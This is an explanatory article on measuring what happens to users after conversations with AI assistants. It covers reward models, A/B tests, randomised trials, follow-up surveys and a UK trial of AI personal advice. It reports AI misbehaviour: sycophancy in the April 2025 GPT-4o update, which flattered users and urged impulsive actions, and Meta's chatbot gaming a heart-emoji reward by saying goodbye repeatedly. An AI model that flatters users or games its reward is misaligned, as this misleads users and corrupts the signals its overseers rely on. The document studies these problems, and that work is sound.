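# Measuring what happens to users after a conversation with an AI assistant

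## Why a rating at the end of a conversation is not enough

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude judge the assistants' answers largely by immediate ratings, which people give during the conversation or just after it. A user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a paid rater reads two replies and picks the better one. But many answers matter mainly because of what someone later does with them, and the results can take months to appear. A delayed outcome is a measurement of something about the user's life, skills, beliefs or actions, taken days to years after the conversation. Delayed outcomes are much harder to collect than immediate ratings, and the methods come mostly from fields such as medicine and economics.

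### From answer to consequence

A user has a steady job that bores her and an offer from a smaller company at higher pay. She describes both to an assistant and asks whether to take the offer. The assistant recommends taking it and gives reasons. She finds the reply clear and encouraging, and clicks thumbs-up. Three months later, she is either glad she moved or looking for work again.

Requests like hers are common. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and about a quarter of those questions concerned work and careers.

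Between the assistant's reply and the state of her life in three months there are five links:

1. The answer: the assistant recommends accepting.
2. The belief: she now thinks the smaller company is stable and her current employer will never promote her.
3. The decision: she makes up her mind, perhaps after talking to her partner.
4. The action: she resigns and signs the new contract.
5. The consequence: her pay, her hours, her mood, and whether the new company is still in business.

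The user gives the thumbs-up right after the first link, while the second is still forming. The rating can reflect whether the reply was clear, on topic and pleasant to read. The last three links have not happened yet and may never happen, since she could like the answer and stay where she is. About 22% of the people in Anthropic's sample mentioned having also looked for help elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that transcripts alone cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards.

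Delayed outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose a user takes a job at a new company after asking an assistant for advice, and the company loses its largest customer in her second month. She is worse off, but the advice may have been the best anyone could give on the facts she typed in. Luck also affects a hindsight rating, the judgement she would give once she knew how the job had turned out. One person's outcome is therefore weak evidence about the quality of one answer. Delayed outcomes become informative only when there are many users and something to compare them with.

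### How ratings reach the model

Companies use ratings both to train models and to decide which models to release.

Developers build an assistant from a model that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. They collect comparisons in which a rater sees one prompt and two replies, and picks one. They then fit a second model, the reward model or preference model, which gives every reply a score. In the standard version, if two replies score a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The score then serves as a reward signal, a number that the assistant is trained to increase through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this step. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' reward signals rate them, and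 an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Companies combine several signals (correctness, safety, whether users like the answer), and the weights they choose shape the resulting model.

This calculation leaves out everything that happens after the rater's choice. A rater comparing two replies to the job-offer question has no job at stake and will never learn what the user did. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Who's in Charge?* that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so a model optimised against them may not serve people's longer-term interests.

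Before a wide release, a company usually runs an A/B test. It moves a small, randomly chosen group of users to the new model and compares them with users still on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

Once a company uses a rating to train or select models, the rating tends to stop tracking what it stood for, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) documents a clear case at Meta, where users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a reply. About one message in a thousand gets one. Meta's researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained the chatbot to raise that predicted score alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with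 the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. The same version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The chatbot also began saying goodbye more often. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and when a user typed something unclear, it sometimes said goodbye over and over. People often send a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. With a third of the weight on hearts, the gain was 9.7%, helpfulness dropped by 4%, and the team saw no repeated goodbyes. So the damage depends a good deal on how much weight training gives to hearts.

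In the same work, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users across ten chatbot versions that nobody had directly optimised for hearts. The score therefore predicted changes in hearts well, but the correlation doesn't show whether hearts are related to anything a user would value in three months. The team's only check on that was to compare hearts with return rates, which they name as a possible future target.

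The most familiar form of the problem with thumbs-up ratings is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. People like agreement, so they give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. If the woman with the job offer writes as though she has half decided to accept it, a sycophantic reply praises her courage and leaves out the question of whether the smaller company makes money.

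### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it, that included better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it.

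Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and no pre-release evaluation tracked it. The company chose to rely on encouraging numbers rather than a few people's impressions.

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about a day.

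It is unclear how much of this the thumbs data caused, because so many changes arrived at once. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It was more guarded in the longer account that followed, where it judged that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who pointed to unintended effects of the system message that the update launched with.

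The A/B test OpenAI used in its release decision was a good experimental design, and it seems to have shown whether people liked the model, as OpenAI intended. But OpenAI later conceded that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy. The company has since tested for sycophancy directly and found it in 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies and under 6% of GPT-5's, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. That is real progress, but such tests examine only the assistant's answer, not what happens to the user afterwards.

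### What immediate ratings catch and miss

Companies have good reasons to keep collecting thumbs ratings. Clicks are easy to collect, and even with hearts on only one message in a thousand, Han and colleagues could gather 100,000 of them for training. Each click is also tied to a particular reply, or at least to a particular conversation, so a developer knows which text to examine. By contrast, three months into her new job, our user may have had two hundred other conversations with the assistant, and nobody could tell which ones had helped or hurt.

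Ratings are also good for catching plain failures, such as code that does not run or a reply that answers the wrong question. Even in its account of the failed update, OpenAI wrote that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong." Anthropic also uses feedback as a source of test material. It takes conversations that users submitted as feedback and in which an older Claude model was sycophantic, has a newer model continue them from the middle, and grades what the newer model writes. Whether the user was pleased does not affect the grade.

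Ratings are least reliable when users like the flaw. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who got the sycophantic one rated its responses about 9% higher in quality than the other group rated theirs. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later reported the same pattern in *Science*, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. The researchers asked participants about their beliefs and intentions but didn't check who later apologised. The results show ratings and intentions moving in opposite directions at the second and third links, which is only suggestive about the fifth.

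Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, to find exchanges that could leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to hand their moral judgements to the model, or lead them to act against their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such effects got thumbs-up more often than average. But the rate was well below average where the transcript showed that someone had already acted, or made a value judgement, against their own values. Many of those transcripts contained regret, as when people sent a partner a message that Claude had drafted and came back to write "it wasn't me." Where users had taken on a false belief and showed signs of acting on it, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they had not noticed anything wrong.

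So a rating can reflect a bad consequence if the consequence happens before the user gives the rating and the user recognises it. A job that turns bad in the third month does so too late to affect the rating. The comparison is limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. It also doesn't show that training on preferences must make things worse. When the same researchers used a standard preference model to pick the best of up to 32 candidate replies to 360 risky prompts, the share of harmful picks changed little.

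### Better off compared with what

Suppose the company writes to everyone who asked about a job offer three months earlier, and 70% of those who accepted say they are happy. This figure alone doesn't show that the advice helped, because 70% might have been happy with any advice, or with none. A control group of similar people who got a different answer, or no answer, shows what would have happened without that advice.

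Similar people are hard to find because those who accept the offer differ from those who turn it down, and some of the differences affect happiness directly. Someone who hates her current job is more likely to leave it and to feel better afterwards, whatever the assistant wrote. This is confounding, where a third factor produces a link between two things. It also occurs in research on chatbots. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week study by Fang and colleagues in which people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes, while the conditions that the researchers assigned made no significant difference. Heavy use may have done harm, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

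Randomisation deals with confounding. If a coin flip determines which users get a blunter assistant, the two groups will be alike on average in age, savings, boredom and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A later difference that is too large to be luck must come from the assistant. Researchers often report its size in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average. If happiness scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the blunter assistant's users end up 0.4 points higher, the effect size is 0.2, which researchers can compare with results on other scales. An effect of 0.2 is modest. If scores are bell-shaped, a random person from the happier group scores higher than a random person from the other group 56% of the time, compared with 76% for an effect of 1.0.

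A company cannot assign people to new jobs at random, but it can randomise the advice it gives them. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2016) describes a similar experiment, in which people who were stuck on a decision used a website to let a virtual coin settle it, then answered surveys two and six months later. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 on whether to quit a job. On important decisions, people who made a change were about a point happier on a ten-point scale than those who did not. But they were also younger, poorer and less often married, so the gap could be due to confounding.

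The coin toss avoids this problem. On important decisions, people whose coin came up for change were nearly 12 percentage points more likely to have changed by six months. Levitt divided the difference in happiness between the two coin groups by the difference in the share who changed. For instance, a happiness gap of 0.2 points would imply an effect of 0.2/0.12, or about 1.7 points, for people whose decision depended on the coin. This works only if the coin affects happiness solely through the decision. That assumption is fairly safe for a coin but less so for an assistant, whose encouragement might cheer someone up even if she changes nothing. Levitt's volunteers were also unusual, since they were largely fans of his books and podcast who were willing to let a coin decide.

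For important decisions, the effect was about one standard deviation at six months, which is very large. At two months, the same calculation had shown no statistically significant effect.

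## Deciding what to measure and when

Levitt would have missed his main result if he had stopped measuring at two months. So anyone studying what happened to users has to decide when to measure, which outcome to measure, whose report of it to rely on, and what to compare it with.

Researchers do best to choose their outcomes and measurement times before they collect any data. Suppose a team measures twenty independent outcomes of a product that has no effect. If each test has the usual 5% chance of a false positive, the team has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect (1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64). It can usually then think of a plausible explanation for that effect.

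### Six kinds of outcome

Take the woman with the job offer again. Researchers could follow up on her in roughly six ways:

| Outcome | Question in her case | What it shows | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Did she resign? | Whether the advice could have had consequences | Whether resigning was wise, or would have happened anyway |
| Regret | Would she choose the same again? | Her own verdict, using facts nobody else has | The role of luck, and the urge to defend a choice she can't undo |
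| Validated scale | How satisfied is she with her life? | A score that researchers can compare across people and studies | Anything the questions leave out |
| Unaided skill | Can she weigh up two contracts without the assistant? | What she has learned or lost | Whether she will ever need to do it alone |
| Belief | How likely does she think the new company is to last the year? | Errors she has picked up | Whether she acts on them |
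| Record | What do her payslips show? | Facts that don't depend on memory | How she feels about them |

A validated scale is a fixed set of questions that researchers have tested on many people and whose answers add up to a score.

Advice that people rate more highly does not necessarily change their behaviour more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They were randomly assigned to discuss the decision first with ChatGPT, with another participant, or with nobody. People rated ChatGPT's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher in quality than others rated the human advice. The average donation was £25.80 after a chat with ChatGPT, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 with no advice, but differences of that size could easily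 be due to chance. Each average is uncertain by about £4 either way, so advice may still have changed donations by a few pounds, but any such change was clearly much smaller than the difference in ratings.

In most studies, researchers ask people what they did instead of observing it. For example, in a large British trial by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 75% of participants said they had followed the advice. Such answers can differ from records. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, assigned at random. Two weeks after the study period, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. The groups did not differ significantly in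 the ChatGPT logs that 326 participants shared. People may have wrongly believed they had cut back, or the logs may have missed a real change, because they covered only ChatGPT and fewer people shared them than answered the survey.

Only the user can report regret, and for most other outcomes the user is the easiest source to reach. Users' reports are least reliable when the assistant may have influenced the judgement they are asked to make. If a sycophantic chatbot has made someone surer that they were right in a quarrel, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, asking them three months later who was right would not be much use. It would be better to ask the other person in the quarrel. An expert can also read the conversation, without knowing how things turned out, and judge whether the advice was sensible given what the user typed. This keeps luck from affecting the judgement, but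 it also ignores what actually happened.

### Long-term effects and the scales for them

Which outcome to pick depends on what effect a team expects or fears. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, sort the long-term effects of chatbots into four groups:

- Socio-affective effects concern feelings and relationships, as when someone becomes attached to a chatbot or leans on it in place of friends.
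- Cognitive effects include skills that fade through lack of practice, and trust that outgrows the assistant's real accuracy.
- Epistemic effects are changes in what people believe and want, from reinforced delusions to a slow drift in politics or life goals.
- Clinical effects are mental illness and compulsive use.

All of these harms build up over many sessions, and a single transcript may contain no sign of them. Someone who brings up depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the subject, but ten mentions spread over ten weeks, one each week, may point to something more serious. The taxonomy lists only harms, so a team that worked from it alone would not measure the woman's higher salary and would never find out that the advice had helped her.

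Mitchell and colleagues also survey scales built in other fields. Psychometric scales measure traits and symptoms, such as personality or depression, while psychosocial scales cover a person's ties to others, including isolation and, in newer versions, dependence on chatbots. Cognitive scales measure things like mental effort and confidence in one's own abilities, but they are a poor substitute for a skills test because people whose skills have declined may still feel capable. Value scales track moral and political views. Well-being scales measure either pleasure and satisfaction or growth and purpose. Utility scales record how useful and pleasant people find a product, so they are similar to thumbs-up ratings.

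A study's result can depend on which scale the researchers choose. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations, but did not significantly change emotional state or broader well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial with students, found that the programme improved positive feelings such as calm but not depression, anxiety or anger. If the researchers had measured only those symptoms, they would have found no emotional benefit.

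A scale has to measure what it is meant to measure, a property psychologists call construct validity. Suppose a company measures dependence by counting messages. An accountant sends the assistant eighty messages a day about spreadsheets and forgets about it at weekends. Another user sends six messages every night and cannot sleep without them. The accountant would score much higher, though the second user is the one who is dependent. A better measure would include questions about distress when the service is down and failed attempts to cut back. Researchers would then check that its scores rise with other signs of dependence and not just with workload.

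Companies have far more chats than survey answers, so one option is to have a model estimate a user's questionnaire score from their messages. Mitchell and colleagues regard this as a starting point, but they warn that without proper validation such estimates are only weak approximations, tied to the context in which researchers developed them. They also point out that people may be in a psychological state without voicing any sign of it. If 10% of users are lonely and a third of those ever write about it, counting every user who mentions it would give a rate of about 3%.

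Counting mentions of loneliness in conversations can also distort comparisons between models. People may confide more in a warmer assistant, so the count would suggest that more of its users are lonely, even if the warmth had helped them. One safeguard is to give a loneliness questionnaire to a sample of each model's users and compare their answers with the estimates.

### How long to wait

A survey an hour after the conversation mostly measures mood, because the user has not acted yet and may still feel good from the encouragement. Two years later, survey answers also reflect many events unrelated to the assistant, such as illnesses, moves, breakups and recessions.

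If an effect fades before researchers measure it, they need more participants to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a trial needs roughly 16/d² people in each of its two groups. That is 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2 and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. So if the effect halves while the researchers wait, they need four times as many participants, and people also drop out during the wait. Zhao and colleagues lost almost a third of their participants by the final survey, two weeks after the study period.

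Some effects may shrink within weeks. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about a breakup. The treatment group's advantage was smaller at one month than at seven days. Both groups kept improving between those two points, as people do after breakups. The difference in how much they improved over that period could have been due to chance, so it is uncertain whether the effect faded.

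Other effects may take time to appear. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in people's sense of competence or autonomy at the end of the two weeks without AI. Two weeks later, they found a difference of 0.18 standard deviations in both. This too could partly reflect who was still answering, but together with Levitt's result it is a reason not to assume that effects are largest at the start.

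A sensible rule is to measure once the consequence has had time to happen, and not much later. For a recipe, that means the same evening or the next day, while the cook still remembers the meal. For help with an exam, the result is one natural measurement, but a student can pass by cramming, so a second test a month or two later, without the assistant, would show whether any of the knowledge lasted. For a medical worry, a few days is enough to find out whether the person called a doctor, and one to three months will often be enough to learn whether the symptom went away or led to a diagnosis. For a career decision, six months to a year seems more reasonable than three months, when the person is still getting used to a new job. These intervals are judgements, not established figures, and measuring at two or three points is safer than relying on one if the team has the resources.

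### Choosing the comparison

In the breakup trial, distress scores had fallen after a month by 9.84 points in the treatment group and 7.26 in the control group, a difference of 2.58. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the full 9.84 points, nearly four times that difference.

Many evaluations lack such a group. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) studied users of the mental-health chatbot Ash and found that their life satisfaction, sleep and other measures improved over four weeks. It compared the gain in life satisfaction with that of people who had taken an eight-week well-being course in an earlier study. This is better than no comparison, but those were different people who had signed up for something else. People also tend to look for a mental-health app when they feel unusually bad,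 and such periods often pass on their own, so Ash may not have caused all of the improvement.

The exercise-coaching study *Bloom* (2025) shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. People whose coaching included a language model reported 80% more physical activity at the end than at the start. But people without the language model improved by almost the same amount (346 units on the activity questionnaire, against 334). Individual gains varied so widely that the study could have missed a modest advantage for either group.

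The right comparison also depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. To find out whether people should consult an assistant, researchers need a comparison group that gets no advice. If the alternative is asking a friend, they need a group that gets advice from a person. Maier and colleagues included both groups. A company deciding whether to release a new model mainly needs to compare it with the old one.

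### Averages and the people they hide

Suppose 950 of 1,000 users gain one point on a well-being scale and the other 50 lose ten. The average rises by 0.45 points, so the product looks mildly beneficial even though one user in twenty is much worse off. A small share of users can also be a large number of people. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so harm to one user in a thousand would affect more than a million people.

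Researchers count how many people change as well as averaging everyone's scores. One of the two common ways to do this is threshold crossing, which counts people whose scores cross a fixed cut-off, such as the score at which a doctor would look into depression. This is easy to explain, but someone just below the cut-off can cross it with a trivial change, and someone already above it can get much worse without being counted.

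Reliable deterioration means a person's score has worsened by more than measurement error would plausibly produce. The usual minimum is 1.96 × s × √(2(1 − r)), where s is the standard deviation of scores and r is the scale's reliability, roughly the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people when nothing has really changed. On a 100-point scale with s = 20 and r = 0.9, a person's score would have to drop by about 17.5 points to count.

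Even then, about one in forty people whose lives hadn't changed would be counted as having deteriorated through measurement error alone, and others will deteriorate for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The important comparison is therefore between the shares of people who deteriorate in each group. Equal shares don't prove that the assistant harmed nobody, since it may have hurt some people and kept as many others from deteriorating.

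### Testing the model instead

All this takes months, and a company may want an answer within days, before it releases a model. One substitute is to test how the model behaves in conversations with simulated users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), did this on a large scale. It defines 809 metrics, each a specific behaviour such as recommending professional help or making value judgements on the user's behalf, and counts 460 of these behaviours as good and 349 as bad.

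For each behaviour, a language model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model then plays the user, making typos and pursuing a hidden aim that puts the assistant under pressure. A judge model reads the transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred. This gives six conversations for each of 809 metrics, or 4,854 per model and 48,540 for the ten models in the first release.

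The models showed the good behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the bad ones 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning and skills, often because they did the student's thinking. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* includes a case similar to the job-offer example. A model offered a balanced way to think about a job decision, but when the user pressed for a definite answer, it told them to turn the offer down.

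This is useful to know, and a developer can learn it within days without putting anyone at risk. A similar test for sycophancy might have stopped the GPT-4o update. The judge model agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, so the scores seem to summarize the models' behavior fairly.

The test had no real user deciding whether to turn down a job, so it cannot show whether a person would have pressed so hard, taken the advice, or been better off for taking it. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that the scores do not directly measure effects on users, and that a model can pass a metric for supporting people's agency without making anyone more autonomous. The scores also come from deliberate stress tests, so they do not show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Other tests of models do not measure outcomes in people either. These include two from OpenAI: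 MentalHealthBench, which evaluates responses in realistic mental-health conversations, and LifeVal, which evaluates help with everyday tasks such as finding childcare.

*ChatBench*, a Microsoft dataset, compared how well two models answered 396 questions alone with how well people answered them with the models' help. The models' own accuracy did not predict the accuracy of the people using them.

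Maier and colleagues found something similar with donations. When they asked ChatGPT directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, close to what human advisers suggested. ImpactBench avoids part of this problem by using whole conversations, but it still relies on simulated users behaving like real ones, and simulated people can be far more prudent than real people. In research on AI financial advice described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, many simulated users retired with more than $1 million, while about 40% of the real people who had written the prompts had under $10,000 in savings.

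Training a user simulator on some of the real conversations in ChatBench raised the correlation between its estimates and real users' accuracy by more than 20 points. Because this training required data from real people, simulation can supplement such data but can't replace it.

### A plan for the job offer

Imagine that a company wants to know whether a blunter version of its assistant, one that raises objections before it recommends anything, is better for people with a job offer than the current version. When an adult user brings up an offer, the assistant invites them to join a year-long study. Those who agree fill in a short survey before they get any advice, and chance determines which version they talk to. The company then collects the following:

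| When | What |
| --- | --- |
| Before the advice | Life satisfaction, pay, and the user's estimate of how likely they are to accept |
| Same day | Thumbs-up or down, the same estimate again, and beliefs about the new employer |
| Two weeks | Whether they accepted |
| Three months | Whether they are in the new job, and whether they would choose the same again |
| Six months | Life satisfaction (the main outcome) and employment |
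| Twelve months | The same again, with payslips from those willing to share them |

The company names one main outcome in advance, life satisfaction at six months, and treats everything else as supporting evidence. It compares everyone who got the blunter version with everyone who got the current one, whether or not they took the job. Comparing only those who accepted would reintroduce confounding, because more of the doubtful users might decline after using the blunter version, and those who accepted would then be keener on the job than those who accepted after using the current one. Separately, career advisers read a sample of the conversations without knowing the outcomes and judge whether the advice was reasonable.

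One conversation probably has a small effect on life satisfaction six months later, so the company plans for 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size requires 1,600 people per group. Adjusting for the survey taken before the advice lowers this number by accounting for some of the differences between people. If life satisfaction in that survey and six months later correlate at 0.6, the requirement is multiplied by 1 − 0.6², which brings it to 1,024. If 40% of participants drop out, the company has to recruit about 1,700 per group, or 3,400 in all. A large service could probably find them, since roughly 15,000 conversations per million in Anthropic's sample were requests for personal guidance about work and careers.

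To look for harm, the company counts how many people in each group have had a reliable deterioration in life satisfaction and how many are out of work and don't want to be. With 1,024 people per group, it would have a more than 80% chance of detecting a rise in either share from 4% to 7%. It would probably miss a rise from 4% to 5%, which could still affect many people on a service with many millions of users.

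## Asking users again after days or weeks

Most of the data in the job-offer plan would come from surveys. Surveys don't require access to anyone's records, and the woman with the offer knows best whether she resigned and how she feels about it. But she may misremember, make things sound better than they are, or never reply. Careful design reduces these problems, and researchers can work out how much the missing replies could bias the results.

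### Running a follow-up survey

Researchers need to collect baseline answers before the conversation, because in three weeks the woman won't reliably remember how satisfied she was with her life or how likely she thought she was to accept the offer. If she was already 90% sure she would accept, her acceptance is weak evidence that the assistant influenced her. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, participants rated before and after the study how comfortable they felt asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice, and the analysis adjusted for the earlier rating.

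A baseline also gives researchers information about people who later drop out. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) makes this point about studies in which people hand over their own usage data. If researchers know nothing about those who refuse, they cannot explain who is missing or adjust for it. A short questionnaire that everyone answers at the start provides that information.

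Researchers should ask for consent to recontact users before the assistant gives advice, so that people who liked the reply aren't the only ones to sign up. The request should state how many surveys there will be, when they will arrive, and whether anyone will link the survey answers to the conversation. It should also collect a contact address that works outside the assistant. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of people who run AI agents, found no workable way to contact 144 of 845 users.

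Everyone should get the survey after the same interval and have the same number of days to answer. Otherwise two groups may differ only because one had longer to act.

For the job offer, the questions could run in this order:

1. What have you done about the offer since we last asked? ("Nothing yet" is one of the options.)
2. What has happened as a result?
3. Would you make the same choice again?
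4. Here is a summary of what the assistant suggested. Which of these things did you do, and which would you have done anyway?
5. Would you ask the assistant about a decision like this again?

Questions about actions come before questions about opinions because someone who has just praised the advice may feel that she ought to have taken it. The summary comes late for a similar reason, since it shows people what they were "supposed" to do. "Did you follow the advice?" is a poor question on its own because someone who had always planned to do what the assistant advised can truthfully answer yes. If the outcome is a skill, a test measures it better than any survey question. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested students without AI a week after they had studied a topic with or without it.

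It is reasonable to send two or three reminders a few days apart, on the same schedule for every group. Payment also helps, as long as it doesn't depend on what users answer. In the analysis, researchers compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, report the number of replies in each, and check whether people who replied differed at baseline from people who didn't.

### The UK AI Security Institute's trial

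The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a trial that included most of these steps. In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being, then chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions to help them settle on one problem. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk for 20 minutes with one of nine set-ups of GPT-4o.

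In eight of the set-ups, the model gave advice about the problem. These covered every combination of three choices: whether the instructions stressed safe practice, whether they called for concrete steps, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people chatted about a hobby or interest.

Right after the chat, participants repeated the questionnaires, rated the conversation and said whether they planned to follow the advice. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them completed a second session. The researchers had paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and offered £18 for the second. Drop-out rates were similar across the nine conditions.

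Each of the main results would have looked quite different without the control group:

| Result with personal advice | What it would suggest alone | Comparison with the hobby chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75.6% reported following the advice | Three in four people act on what a chatbot tells them about their lives | 59.5% reported following advice from the hobby chat |
| Well-being rose briefly after the chat | Getting advice makes people feel better | Well-being was lower than after a hobby chat (−0.09) |
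| Well-being was roughly back at its starting level by the follow-up | The benefit of the advice wears off | No clear difference (−0.02) |
| About 6–8% had worse depression or anxiety scores at the follow-up | Advice harms about one person in fourteen | Similar rates in every condition |

The well-being score combines 90 questionnaire items, and one point on it is roughly one standard deviation, so even the gap just after the chat was small. The researchers measured worsening with two short screening questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety. They counted people who crossed the clinical cut-off and, separately, people whose score rose by at least two points. Scores on such short questionnaires vary a good deal over three weeks whatever people do.

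The gap of 16 percentage points in advice-following is hard to interpret because GPT-4o also gave advice in the hobby chats, about 0.4 pieces per exchange. The trial therefore compared advice on personal problems with advice on hobbies, and neither percentage is the share of people who did something they would not have done without the model. Similarly, the trial would have found no difference in well-being if both kinds of chat had helped people equally, or hurt them equally, compared with no chat.

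The study could also easily have missed a rise in the deterioration rate from 7% to 9%. The control group had only about 240 people at the follow-up, so 7% of it is 17 people, and the difference between that group and everyone who got personal advice is uncertain by more than three percentage points either way. A second model screened GPT-4o's messages and replaced any it flagged as harmful before participants saw them. The findings concern one filtered conversation in a general population, and they don't show what months of unfiltered use do to someone in crisis.

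Personalisation raised advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. Personalised models were assigned at random, so this is evidence of a causal effect, though a small one that was barely distinguishable from zero. At the follow-up, people who got personalised advice had slightly higher well-being than people who got non-personalised advice (0.05), but no higher than people who had the hobby chat. A company that compared its adviser only with and without personal data would miss the second result, and might announce that personalised advice improves people's lives.

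### Who acted on the advice, and whether it helped them

A three-week follow-up is slow, so it would be useful to know which immediate answers predict what people do later. In the British trial, the best predictor was how strongly people said they intended to follow the advice. With their other ratings held constant, each extra point on the intention scale nearly doubled the odds that they later reported following it. For example, if 75% of people at one point on the scale report following the advice, about 85% would at the next point up.

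People were also somewhat more likely to follow surprising advice. Ratings of how concrete, safe or personally valuable the advice was did not detectably help predict whether people followed it. The model's overall sycophancy didn't either, although an exploratory analysis linked flattery to more advice-following. People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

The link between intention and action may be weaker than these figures suggest, because the same person reported both. Someone who has told a researcher "I'll do it" has a reason to report three weeks later that she did. Studies that observed behaviour give more reason for caution. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but the actual rate of use was 54%. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared three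 versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot. The version with the highest average intention to follow its suggestions was not the one whose users walked the most. Only 13 people finished that study, and the intention scores were nearly identical, so it shows little more than that the two measures can easily differ.

Asking users whether they intend to act on the advice is still worthwhile. It takes one question, and the answer seems to predict later action better than features of the transcript, such as how many questions the user asked. But acting on advice can leave users better or worse off, so their intentions don't show whether the advice will help them.

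The people who followed GPT-4o's advice appeared to benefit. At the follow-up, their well-being had improved by 0.11 points more than that of people who got personal advice but did not follow it. They also agreed more strongly, by about one point on a five-point scale, that the advice had made them feel better.

The link between following advice and feeling better is weak evidence that the advice helped. It may be due to confounding, since people who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons. The hobby group showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.17 between followers and the rest. If acting on advice about a real problem helped, we would expect a larger gap among people who had brought a real problem. Followers were also ahead immediately after the conversation, by 0.05 in the advice groups and 0.13 in the hobby group, before they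 could have followed any advice.

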